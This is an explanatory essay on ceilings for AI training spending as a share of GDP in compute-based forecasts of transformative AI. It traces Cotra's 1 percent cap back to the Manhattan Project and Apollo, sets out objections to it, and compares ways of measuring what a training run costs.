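# Ceilings on AI Training Spending as a Share of Economic Output

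## What a spending ceiling does in a timeline model

In forecasts of artificial intelligence, a spending ceiling is the highest share of economic output that a forecaster allows AI spending to reach. The spending is usually the cost of the most expensive single computation that any developer has completed by a given date. Forecasters need a ceiling because one influential family of models estimates when advanced AI will arrive from how much computing somebody could pay for, and that spending has grown too fast to extrapolate for long. The best-known ceiling, 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy, comes from *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that the researcher Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

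Developers train a modern AI system by feeding examples to a neural network, a very large mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve its answers. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay guide to Cotra's method, describes this as trial and error on a massive scale. A training run is the single computation that produces a model, and researchers measure its size in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer.

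The price-performance of computing is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. It improves when chips get faster at the same price, or cheaper at the same speed. Separately, algorithmic progress occurs when researchers find methods that reach the same ability with fewer FLOP. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition had been halving every 16 months. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, and gross world product (GWP) is the same for the whole world.

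### Affordable computation and the forecast date

A compute-based timeline model compares two quantities for every future year. One is the computation that the best-funded developer could afford:

affordable computation in year t = dollars spent on the largest run in year t × FLOP per dollar in year t

The other quantity is the computation needed to train a transformative system. Cotra estimated this requirement for 2020 methods, then lowered it year by year to allow for algorithmic progress. The forecast date is the first year in which the required computation is affordable. Karnofsky states the same condition in money, as the point when the amount AI labs can spend equals the cost of the training run. In 2021 he put that cost at around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

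*Transformative AI and Compute*, a study from Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, explains that budget, price-performance and algorithmic progress multiply together. A tenfold increase in spending therefore brings the date forward by the same amount as a tenfold increase in chip performance per dollar, but the ceiling limits only spending.

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2022 guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, puts the center of one of her lower estimates for a transformative system at 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods. At that requirement, the $1 billion run falls short by a factor of 250,000. If the ceiling lets the budget rise to $300 billion, the extra spending covers a factor of 300, and cheaper computing and better methods have to supply the remaining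 factor of about 830. If the ceiling is $30 billion, they have to supply a factor of about 8,300. Both improve slowly in Cotra's model, with the price of computation halving every two and a half years and the FLOP requirement halving every two to three.

Recent growth in training computation has also depended heavily on rising spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation in frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, training costs 3.5-fold, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys by 49 percent. Together, the growth in costs and in performance per dollar implies 5.2-fold growth in computation, which roughly matches the reported rate, although the figures do not all cover the same years. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. If spending were held to a fixed share of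 an economy growing 3 percent a year, training computation would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and an increase that used to take one year would take nearly four.

The ceiling is still a less uncertain input than the compute requirement. Cotra's central estimates of that requirement ranged from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a spread of thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), whereas the range from 0.1 percent to 100 percent of an economy spans only three.

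### Why spending growth has to end

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated what developers had paid to train 41 models, each among the ten largest by training computation when it was released. The cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). The most expensive publicly announced run was that of OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated $40 million. Extrapolating from there, the paper projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, said that somebody would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

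In this example, AI training spending starts at $1 billion and grows 2.4-fold a year. The economy starts at $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of the United States economy in 2025, and grows by 3 percent a year after inflation.

| Years from start | Cost of the largest run | Yearly output of the economy | Run as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $30 trillion | 0.003% |
| 3 | $14 billion | $33 trillion | 0.04% |
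| 6 | $191 billion | $36 trillion | 0.5% |
| 7 | $459 billion | $37 trillion | 1.2% |
| 9 | $2.6 trillion | $39 trillion | 6.7% |
| 12 | $37 trillion | $43 trillion | 85% |
| 13 | $88 trillion | $44 trillion | 199% |

The run's cost passes 1 percent of economic output during the seventh year and reaches 100 percent during the thirteenth. Long before then, paying for it would require cutting spending on food and hospitals. Faster economic growth would delay this only slightly. Even if the economy grew by 10 percent a year, faster than any rich country grows, the cost would still overtake total output after about 13 years. If the cost grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's dashboard, it would overtake output in less than nine years.

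So spending on the largest run cannot outgrow the economy for very long. The arithmetic is equally consistent with the growth stopping at 0.1 percent of output or at 10 percent. While costs are growing this fast, the level of the ceiling has little effect on when spending reaches it, because the cost of a run rises from 1 percent of output to 10 percent in less than three years. But a higher ceiling leaves the developer with a larger budget in every year afterwards.

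Growth can also fade for reasons unrelated to a ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a 2018 analysis by Ryan Carey of the much steeper growth in computation that OpenAI had just reported. Carey assumed that spending could not exceed 1 percent of US GDP and concluded that the trend had between 3.5 and 10 years left. The limit did not come into play. Epoch AI later judged OpenAI's growth rate too aggressive and found evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. GPT-4, released five years after Carey's analysis, cost a tiny fraction of 1 percent of GDP. A ceiling is an upper bound on spending, and a modeller who treats it as the level spending will certainly reach is making a second assumption.

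### Willing to spend, able to raise, possible to buy

Three limits can stop the budget for a training run from growing, and they need not all be at the same percentage of economic output.

An actor may have the money for a training run and decide not to spend it. A firm weighs the cost of the run against the profit it expects from the model. A government weighs the military or economic advantage against other demands on its budget. A large state could afford to spend 1 percent of GDP, so whether it does depends mostly on its priorities. Cotra uses the term "willingness to spend" for the amount the best-funded developer would pay for the computation in one training run in a given year.

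A firm must also be able to raise the money. The largest AI developers are planning data centers and chip purchases that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Those sums far exceed the developers' current profits and may exceed what they can raise by themselves. Using Anthropic as a test case, Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending does not appear to be that of a firm short of financing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it paid nearly $10 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. These totals cover all of a firm's computing, including what it uses to serve customers, and a single training run costs much less.

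Physical supply also limits how fast training runs can grow. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, and a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new chips must double every year, which cannot continue indefinitely. There is some slack for now. Epoch AI argued in a 2026 essay that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the frontier developers, and they could outbid other users. Speeding up chip production would be harder. In the same essay, Epoch AI estimated that the whole AI sector spends close to $1 trillion a year on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers, and judged that a marked acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

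Physical limits can constrain training before a spending ceiling does. When Epoch AI asked how large a run a centralized American project could manage, it found that chips would limit the project before electricity did. The project could still reach, by the end of 2027, a scale of training that an earlier Epoch AI study had considered for the end of the decade. Its yearly cost would be a smaller share of US GDP than NASA's budget was during the Apollo program, so a government running such a project might run out of chips to buy while it still had plenty of money to spend.

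In most timeline models the ceiling stands for the first two limits, willingness and the ability to raise funds. Physical scarcity hardly appears. The formula for affordable computation multiplies the budget by a single figure for FLOP per dollar, whether the buyer wants a thousand chips or most of a year's world production. A real buyer spending 1 percent of GDP would push up the price of chips and wait in line for power, and so would get less computation than the formula predicts. Cotra did assume that price-performance eventually levels off, after about six orders of magnitude of improvement, but that limits how good chips can become rather than how many factories can deliver in a given year.

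### What a modeller has to decide

"One percent of GDP" sounds like a complete specification and leaves most of the decisions open.

A modeller first has to specify which spending the ceiling limits. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of GPT-4's training run at $40 million, which covers energy and only the part of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million. The amortized cost is much lower because chips lose value gradually, by about 28 percent over a year in this calculation, and are used for other work after the run. At GPT-4's ratio of twenty to one, a run with an amortized cost of 1 percent of GDP would need hardware worth 20 percent of GDP. Cottier and colleagues also estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run. A ceiling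 could also apply to yearly investment by a firm or the whole sector, in which case the same percentage would leave much less for any single run.

A ceiling stated as a percentage must also specify which economy's output it uses, and from which year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* follows Cotra in treating about 1 percent of US GDP as an important threshold, which it puts at $233 billion based on 2021 output. For the $30 trillion economy in the table above, 1 percent is $300 billion. One percent of world output is roughly four times the US figure. A modeller who uses world output is also making an assumption about who pays, since no government can tax the whole world, although a firm can sell to most of it.

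The level of the ceiling has to be based on evidence. Cotra looked to megaprojects, which are very large, centrally directed programs such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Others could look to war economies, private investment booms such as the building of the railways, or the profit that a transformative system might earn. These differ in who pays and what counts as a cost. For example, a government program that ran for years and paid for buildings and salaries is an awkward comparison for a few months of computation by a private company.

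Finally, the model needs a rule for what happens at the ceiling. The simplest rule lets spending grow at its old rate until it hits the cap and then ties it to GDP growth. Cotra used a smoother curve, in which spending growth slows as it nears the cap, while the cap rises with an economy that grows about 3 percent a year. Under either rule, most of the later growth in affordable computation has to come from price-performance. Karnofsky suggests that AI well short of transformative could still earn a great deal of money and take up a growing part of the economy, which would let its developers pay for larger runs sooner. These rules leave out that possibility. If AI speeds up economic growth before the forecast date, a ceiling at a constant percentage of GDP also rises faster, but a model that fixes growth at 3 percent excludes this effect.

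## How the one-percent ceiling was first justified

The figure of one percent of GDP entered this debate two years before Cotra's report, when forecasters were trying to work out how long the rapid growth in training computation could last. In May 2018 OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every 3.4 months. The title refers to a 2012 image classifier and a 2017 Go-playing system. Researchers had achieved most of this growth by paying to run more chips in parallel. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually stop the growth but thought the limit was far away, because the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy and the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion.

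Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, estimated what the trend would cost. The computation used in the largest experiments was growing about tenfold a year while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a figure that includes the experiments before the final run. He based the upper limit on the US government, which he thought was the richest buyer. By his account it had spent 1 percent of annual GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5 percent on NASA during Apollo, so he supposed it could spend at most 1 percent, or $200 billion, on a single AI experiment. If the trend continued, the cost would reach that sum in five to six years.

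Private companies could not sustain the trend for as long as a government could. Carey assumed they could spend up to $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year, which would sustain it for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years, slightly longer than private money could support on Carey's figures. The top of Carey's range, ten years, requires a government buyer and new hardware that makes computation a thousand times cheaper than ordinary progress would.

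Carey's figure of 1 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project is too high for a yearly rate. His footnote calls it peak spending, but the 2017 report he quotes, by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, puts the project's three-year cost at nearly 1 percent of GDP in 1945. Spread evenly, that is a third of a percent a year. The difference hardly mattered for Carey's purpose, because with costs rising tenfold in little more than a year, cutting the ceiling to a third ends the trend only six to eight months sooner. The same error would matter more in a model that runs to 2100, where the ceiling sets the budget for decades.

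Carey described his figures as upper bounds, and the trend ended well before reaching them. A 2021 note, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation in the largest runs had not doubled in the almost three years since OpenAI's post. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later cited training costs and the limited supply of chips among its reasons to expect a slowdown. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a second reply to OpenAI, treated the brevity of the trend as grounds for pessimism about progress. People in other fields, such as drug development, usually see fast-rising research costs as a bad sign for future results.

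### From $1 billion to $100 billion

Cotra needed a budget for every year up to 2100. She derived the budgets up to 2040 from company finances and the later ones from megaprojects. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes the relevant pages of Cotra's draft.

She began with a $1 billion training run in 2025. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had used about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and she guessed that some company had already trained an unreleased model two to eight times larger, at a cost of $2 million to $8 million. Spending would have to double about every six months to reach $1 billion by 2025. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. But her evidence did not show that companies would be willing to spend as much as $1 billion.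 She expected several of them to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that offered promising research results but little immediate revenue, and her conservative forecast for 2025 was $300 million. In 2022, after a market downturn that hit technology companies hard, she called the $1 billion run a little less likely.

She imagined a company in 2040 that had already spent $1 billion on a training run and now had the chance to train a transformative model. She estimated the company's budget for it in four steps.

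1. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Facebook and Amazon more than $50 billion each. A few executives could commit tens of billions of it fairly quickly.
2. The market value of such a company was about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought it possible to borrow 10 to 50 percent of that, $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project of this kind.
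3. She expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving. By 2040, she guessed, one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project.
4. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would bring the cost of the whole project to between two and ten times the cost of computation for the final run. She concluded that about $100 billion would be available for that run.

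With these inputs, cash and borrowing together come to between $150 billion and $600 billion at 2019 values. Dividing that by two to ten leaves $15 billion to $300 billion for the final run, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is $67 billion. Cotra's $100 billion is somewhat higher, which seems fair because she expected the companies to grow for another twenty years.

Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 is 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years, while Hadshar gives two in one place and 2.5 in another. If only $15 billion were available in 2040, spending would double every 3.8 years; with $300 billion, it would double every 1.8 years. Pessimistic assumptions about corporate borrowing would therefore lower Cotra's growth rate considerably, while optimistic ones would raise it only a little.

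### From a whole program to a single run

Cotra added the cap because spending cannot double every two years until 2100. She expected spending on computation eventually to keep pace with the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3 percent a year, the American average over the last few decades. She estimated that the Manhattan Project cost a total of about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that Apollo cost about 3.6 percent, spread over its four peak years. Based on these two projects, she assumed that a single training run could cost at most about 1 percent of GDP.

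Both percentages compare several years of spending with a single year's economic output. The table divides each percentage by the number of years it covers, then applies Cotra's ratio of total project cost to final-run cost, which ranges from two to ten.

| Share of one year's GDP | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program, as Cotra gives it | 1.7% over 5 years | 3.6% over 4 years |
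| Average per year | 0.34% | 0.9% |
| A run that takes half of the total | 0.85% | 1.8% |
| A run that takes a tenth of the total | 0.17% | 0.36% |

One percent of GDP is more than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program spent in an average year, but less than either spent in total. The comparison therefore works only if a single training run can use several years of a program's funding, and even then the run would take a large share of it. A run at 1 percent of GDP would use 28 percent of all spending in a program the size of Apollo, which is within the 10 to 50 percent that Cotra's ratio implies, but 59 percent in one the size of the Manhattan Project, which is above that range. Cotra allowed for a project's other costs when she worked from company finances, but not when she based the cap on the cost of these programs.

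The comparison is even less exact because she priced computation at the rental rate for a chip, about $1 an hour, whereas the Manhattan Project had to pay for its plants in full.

The historical figures better support a ceiling below one percent. In *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on Cotra's report, Scott Alexander judged the plausibility of Cotra's $100 billion training run in 2040 by comparing it with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost about 0.5 percent of GDP, or $100 billion in present-day terms. The amounts match closely, but the comparison supports a ceiling only half as high as Cotra's, and only if a single run costs as much as the project did in its entire peak year.

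Cotra expected the largest training run in 2040 to cost about a quarter of the cap, which would be about $410 billion that year (1 percent of US GDP, assuming 3 percent annual growth). If spending kept doubling every 2.3 years, it would reach the cap around 2045. Rejecting the megaprojects as a basis for the cap would therefore have little effect on her probabilities for dates before 2040.

A reader of the draft objected to tying the cap to one country's GDP, since the spender might well be a multinational company that depends on the world economy. The reader estimated that using world output instead would add at most two or three doublings, or four to six years of spending growth. Cotra replied that she had considered world output but would then want a lower percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She chose GDP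 because it offered more reference points.

Cotra was not very attached to the answer. In the same exchange, she suggested estimating how much surplus a transformative model would create, how much of it the developer would capture and how large that firm would be, and then working out how much a rational firm should invest. The reader expected some of the money to come from owners with motives other than profit, but Cotra thought it more likely that firms would spend less than the rational amount, because even an extremely profitable project can run short of capital.

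### Dewey's estimate from the same programs

A year later, Daniel Dewey used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to reach a lower estimate. His *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) put the computation budget of the largest runs over the next 20 to 50 years at $1 billion to $100 billion. Dewey sought only the right order of magnitude and relied heavily on Cotra's ideas and data, so his estimate is weak independent confirmation.

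The lower figure comes from fields where expensive experiments are common. A Mars lander costs $1 billion to $3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, costs about $1 billion a year to run. Dewey based the upper figure on a scenario in which AI had become critical to international competition and a government had set up a program like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He described those two projects as costing about 1 percent of GDP a year for a few years.

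Dewey's estimates, scaled to 2020 GDP, are about $60 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and about $140 billion for Apollo. US GDP that year was about $21 trillion, so the shares are 0.3 and 0.7 percent, both below one percent. Dewey then divided the yearly budget among a few large runs, which Cotra's cap does not do, and got $10 billion to $100 billion for each. The most expensive run would have cost about 0.5 percent of US GDP in 2020, half of Cotra's maximum.

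He estimated that the largest future training runs would use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP. Uncertainty about budgets accounts for two of those six orders of magnitude, and uncertainty about the future price of computation for the other four.

### Objections to the cap

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are famous partly because they were so large, and governments have spent far less on many other technologies they thought important. The two programs therefore suggest the most a state might spend, but they are a poor guide to what it probably will spend. This objection applies only partly to Cotra, who called 1 percent a maximum and based her estimate for 2040 on company finances. But her curve keeps rising towards the cap after 2040, and in those decades she also uses the maximum as her central forecast.

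Some forecasters ignored megaprojects and started from what training runs cost at the time. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked its participants how much developers would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by 2024, 2030 and 2050. About thirty superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, answered. Their median forecast for 2024 was $35 million, and their later forecasts implied that spending would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million by 2050. Hadshar reports that forecasters who gave low figures applied a modest multiplier to current costs, while those who gave high figures used reference points such as company budgets and past megaprojects.

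The forecasters were cautious because training costs seemed to have stayed near $10 million for several years and technology companies were cutting budgets. Some expected developers to assemble future systems from many small experiments, so no single run would need to be very expensive. Others doubted that anyone would want a run to last more than a few months, which limits how much can be spent on it.

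Their estimate for 2024 was too low. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date had already passed it, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. This is evidence against extrapolating modestly from present costs, at least when those costs are rising quickly, but it is little evidence about whether 1 percent is the right ceiling.

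When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and slower spending growth accounted for more of the shift than any other input. The cap played no part, because the comparison left it at 1 percent and spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years would still be under $20 billion in 2100, too little to reach the cap.

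Another difficulty is how much wealth a private developer would need. In 2021, a run at 1 percent of GDP would have cost $233 billion, more than Google's yearly revenue at the time, which Dewey puts at roughly $180 billion. A company willing to spend a tenth of its revenue on such a run would need revenue equal to 10 percent of GDP. Cotra replies that successful AI would make these companies larger and let them borrow more. Dewey thought that by 2030 or 2040 a technology company might reasonably spend as much on one key project as it had earned in all of 2020. Some tournament participants suggested that AI's effect on the economy could raise the spending ceiling arbitrarily high.

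All of these replies hold only if earlier AI systems have earned a great deal of money, or have at least convinced investors that the next one will. Lennart Heim, a specialist in the governance of computing power, told Fortune (2024) that a model's capabilities would "need to be quite good" to justify spending 1 percent of GDP on one training run. Cotra's account of how spending climbs to $100 billion is about companies' cash and credit. It gives no reason to expect a government, which could pay without waiting for profits, to take over.

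A government might also get more computation for its money. One commenter on Cotra's model noted that Nvidia was charging about $33,000 for its H100 chip and guessed from the size of the silicon that the company could break even at $1,500. A state that forced the price down to that level would get 22 times as much computation for 1 percent of GDP. If spending doubles every two years, as in Cotra's model, it would take about nine years to grow by the same factor.

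The guess is probably far too generous, because a chip's cost includes expensive memory and years of design work as well as silicon. Cotra had also allowed for some of the discount in 2022, when she revised her price of computation partly because big companies pay two to three times less than the rental price she had used. In any case, a lower chip price raises FLOP per dollar but does not affect what share of GDP a state would spend.

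The cap may not matter to people who expect transformative AI very soon. Marius Hobbhahn adapted Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got earlier dates, and by December 2023 his median was 2030 or earlier. On Cotra's spending path, the largest training run in 2030 costs about $5 billion, less than 0.02 percent of US GDP, so a 1 percent ceiling doesn't affect a forecast that early.

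That holds only if spending stays near her path. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* reports a later finding that she had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that combines spending, chip prices and better methods. If spending started from her $1 billion in 2025 but grew at the historical rate Cottier and colleagues measured, it would reach the cap by about 2032, more than a decade earlier than on her path.

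## Choosing what to measure: one run or all AI spending, national or world output

Cotra's cap applies to the computation in one training run, at rental prices, but "AI spending" can also mean several much larger sums. A firm whose largest run costs 0.02 percent of US GDP may own hardware worth 0.5 percent, so spending can be far below a cap of one percent of GDP or close to it, depending on which sum a modeller counts.

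### What one run costs

The narrowest measure is the amortized cost of the final run. To estimate it, Cottier and colleagues took the price of the chips, added the other parts of the servers, and then added about 23 percent for the network that links the servers together. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so the loss during a run is:

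amortized hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32

The factor 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of ten. The method adds electricity separately, which averages 9 percent of the total. It leaves out the data center building, its staff and the cost of acquiring training data.

This method gives the growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, which depends somewhat on the sample. Google does not sell its own AI chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their value. Without the models Google trained on those chips, the rate is about threefold. Growth since GPT-4 looks slower. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive run, which rose roughly tenfold after inflation between March 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. The most expensive run as of July 2026 cost hundreds of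 millions of dollars. The database may be missing more expensive ones because there is little data on closed models after early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges.

A developer that rents its chips also pays for the owner's profit. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same kind of runs at public cloud rates, the costs were about twice as high on average, though they grew at nearly the same rate. Large developers negotiate discounts, so public rates probably overstate what they pay. Epoch AI used cloud prices to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with a logarithmic midpoint of about $390 million, so outsiders may know the cost of training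 even a famous model only to within a factor of three either way.

The purchase price of the hardware is much higher than the amortized cost, twenty times as high in GPT-4's case. Someone has to raise this money before training can start, so the purchase price is the better measure for forecasting whether a developer could finance a run. The amortized cost better measures what the developer gives up by using its chips for this run instead of something else.

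### The rest of a developer's computing

Most of the computation that developers buy for research does not go into final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computation in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released.

The $5 billion is partly an assumption. Documents that investors received in September 2024, and that journalists later saw, gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and doubled the research figure. Without the doubling, the total is $4 billion and the share of the final runs is 12 percent. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. Neither the doubling nor the projections change the rough size of the share, but uncertainty about the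 cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive of the runs, could move it by several points. The $500 million covers several models, so the share of the largest single run was smaller.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research computing costs when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three firms, which are a small sample but differ in size, country and business. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP than of money, because experiments leave chips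 idle more often.

The three firms' research computing thus cost about four to ten times as much as their final runs, compared with 1.2 to 4 times in Cottier and colleagues, who counted only the work behind a single model. The OpenAI total also includes basic research and models that the company never released. The ratio a forecaster needs depends on the source of the ceiling. The Manhattan Project's budget covered everything, including scientists, and Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing four well-known models. If a national AI program had a budget of 1 percent of GDP and divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024, its final runs would get less than 0.1 percent of GDP.

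A program built around one enormous run might divide its computing differently. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, the leading company uses about 20 percent of its computing for training runs and 35 percent for research experiments.

AI companies also spend money on serving customers. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of around $9.7 billion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

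A single company's capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends in a year on long-lived assets, is a poor guide to the cost of a training run. OpenAI rented nearly all of its AI hardware in 2024, so its capex would have made its training look almost free. Google's capex would overstate its training costs. The company says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, the division that trains its frontier models, uses slightly less than half of the total. Capex also pays for things other than chips. The big cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of it was for data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Adding Anthropic's rental payments to Amazon's capex would also count some of the same chips twice.

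### Converting a run into hardware

The share of a chip's working life that a single run can use depends on the run's length, and a run is worth continuing only up to a point. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting later shortens the run but lets the developer use cheaper chips and better methods. Suppose also that chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, and that the developer cannot change either once the run has begun. A run of L years then yields effective computation proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g.

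Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35-fold, for a combined 4.05-fold. That gives g = ln 4.05, or about 1.4, and a longest sensible run of 0.71 years, or between eight and nine months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027. Until then, developers can make a run bigger, and raise its amortized cost, by keeping the same chips on it for longer, but afterwards they will need more chips.

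If a firm owns $150 billion of AI hardware with a working life of five years and uses a third of it for one six-month training run, the run occupies $50 billion of equipment for a tenth of its life. The run's amortized cost, excluding electricity, is therefore $5 billion.

The table shows the same firm under each measure. It uses the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projection of $31.8 trillion for 2026 US GDP, as reported in Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The cloud price is twice the amortized cost, as in Cottier and colleagues' sample. The last row adds buildings, power equipment and land at the ratio Epoch AI considers typical, $14 billion for every $30 billion of computing hardware.

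| What the modeller counts | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of the run | $5 billion | 0.016% |
| The run at cloud prices | $10 billion | 0.03% |
| A year's amortized cost of all the firm's hardware | $30 billion | 0.09% |
| Purchase price of the hardware on the run | $50 billion | 0.16% |
| Purchase price of all the firm's hardware | $150 billion | 0.47% |
| The same with buildings, power equipment and land | $220 billion | 0.69% |

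The largest figure is 44 times the smallest. The firm in this example also devotes a large share of its yearly computing, one sixth, to its final run, while OpenAI's final runs in 2024 took about 7 percent of its total computing spending.

Even the $5 billion depends on an accounting choice. With the depreciation rate in Cottier and colleagues, the same six months on $50 billion of new hardware would cost $8 billion. Epoch AI assumed in its 2023 cost report that developers replace hardware after two years, which would raise the cost to $12.5 billion. In a later Epoch AI model of data center costs, the annual cost of servers is 24 percent of their price, including a return for investors, which would give $6 billion. Nobody knows yet how long current chips will stay useful. In the later Epoch AI model, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its equipment lasts three years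 and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

If a six-month run has an amortized cost of 1 percent of GDP and the hardware lasts five years, the developer needs hardware worth 10 percent of GDP for the run, half of what GPT-4's ratio implies. A nine-month run at the same cost would need hardware worth 6.7 percent. Cotra priced her runs at rental rates, which are perhaps double the amortized cost, so a six-month run at her cap would need hardware worth about 5 percent.

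In 2026 dollars, 10 percent of US GDP is $3.2 trillion. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would buy servers that draw about 106 gigawatts, more than fifty times the capacity OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025. The whole sector's capex in 2026 is close to $1 trillion a year, of which about $680 billion goes to hardware if hardware accounts for its typical share. At that rate, worldwide purchases of AI hardware would take nearly five years to total $3.2 trillion, and by then the oldest chips would be due for replacement. A ceiling of 1 percent on the amortized cost of one run is therefore far more permissive than it sounds. To reach it, a developer would need most of the world's chips or an industry several times larger than the present one.

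### National or world output

Cotra chose national GDP for its historical reference points, but someone modelling a private company may reasonably prefer gross world product (GWP), since the company can sell and borrow abroad. For a state-funded project, the obvious choice is the GDP of the state that pays. This can be a severe restriction for smaller economies, because chips cost roughly the same for every buyer. If a country's economy is a tenth the size of America's, 1 percent of its GDP buys only about a tenth as many chips as 1 percent of America's.

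The conversion to GWP is simple if both figures come from the same source and edition. The US GDP figure of $31.8 trillion comes from the IMF's October 2025 projections (IMF 2025), which put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion at market exchange rates. The US share is 25.7 percent, so 1 percent of US GDP, $318 billion, equals 0.26 percent of GWP. The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a slightly higher world total, $126.3 trillion. Voronoi's *The $126T Global Economy in One Giant Chart*, based on that edition, still shows the US share as just over a quarter, so the conversion hardly changes.

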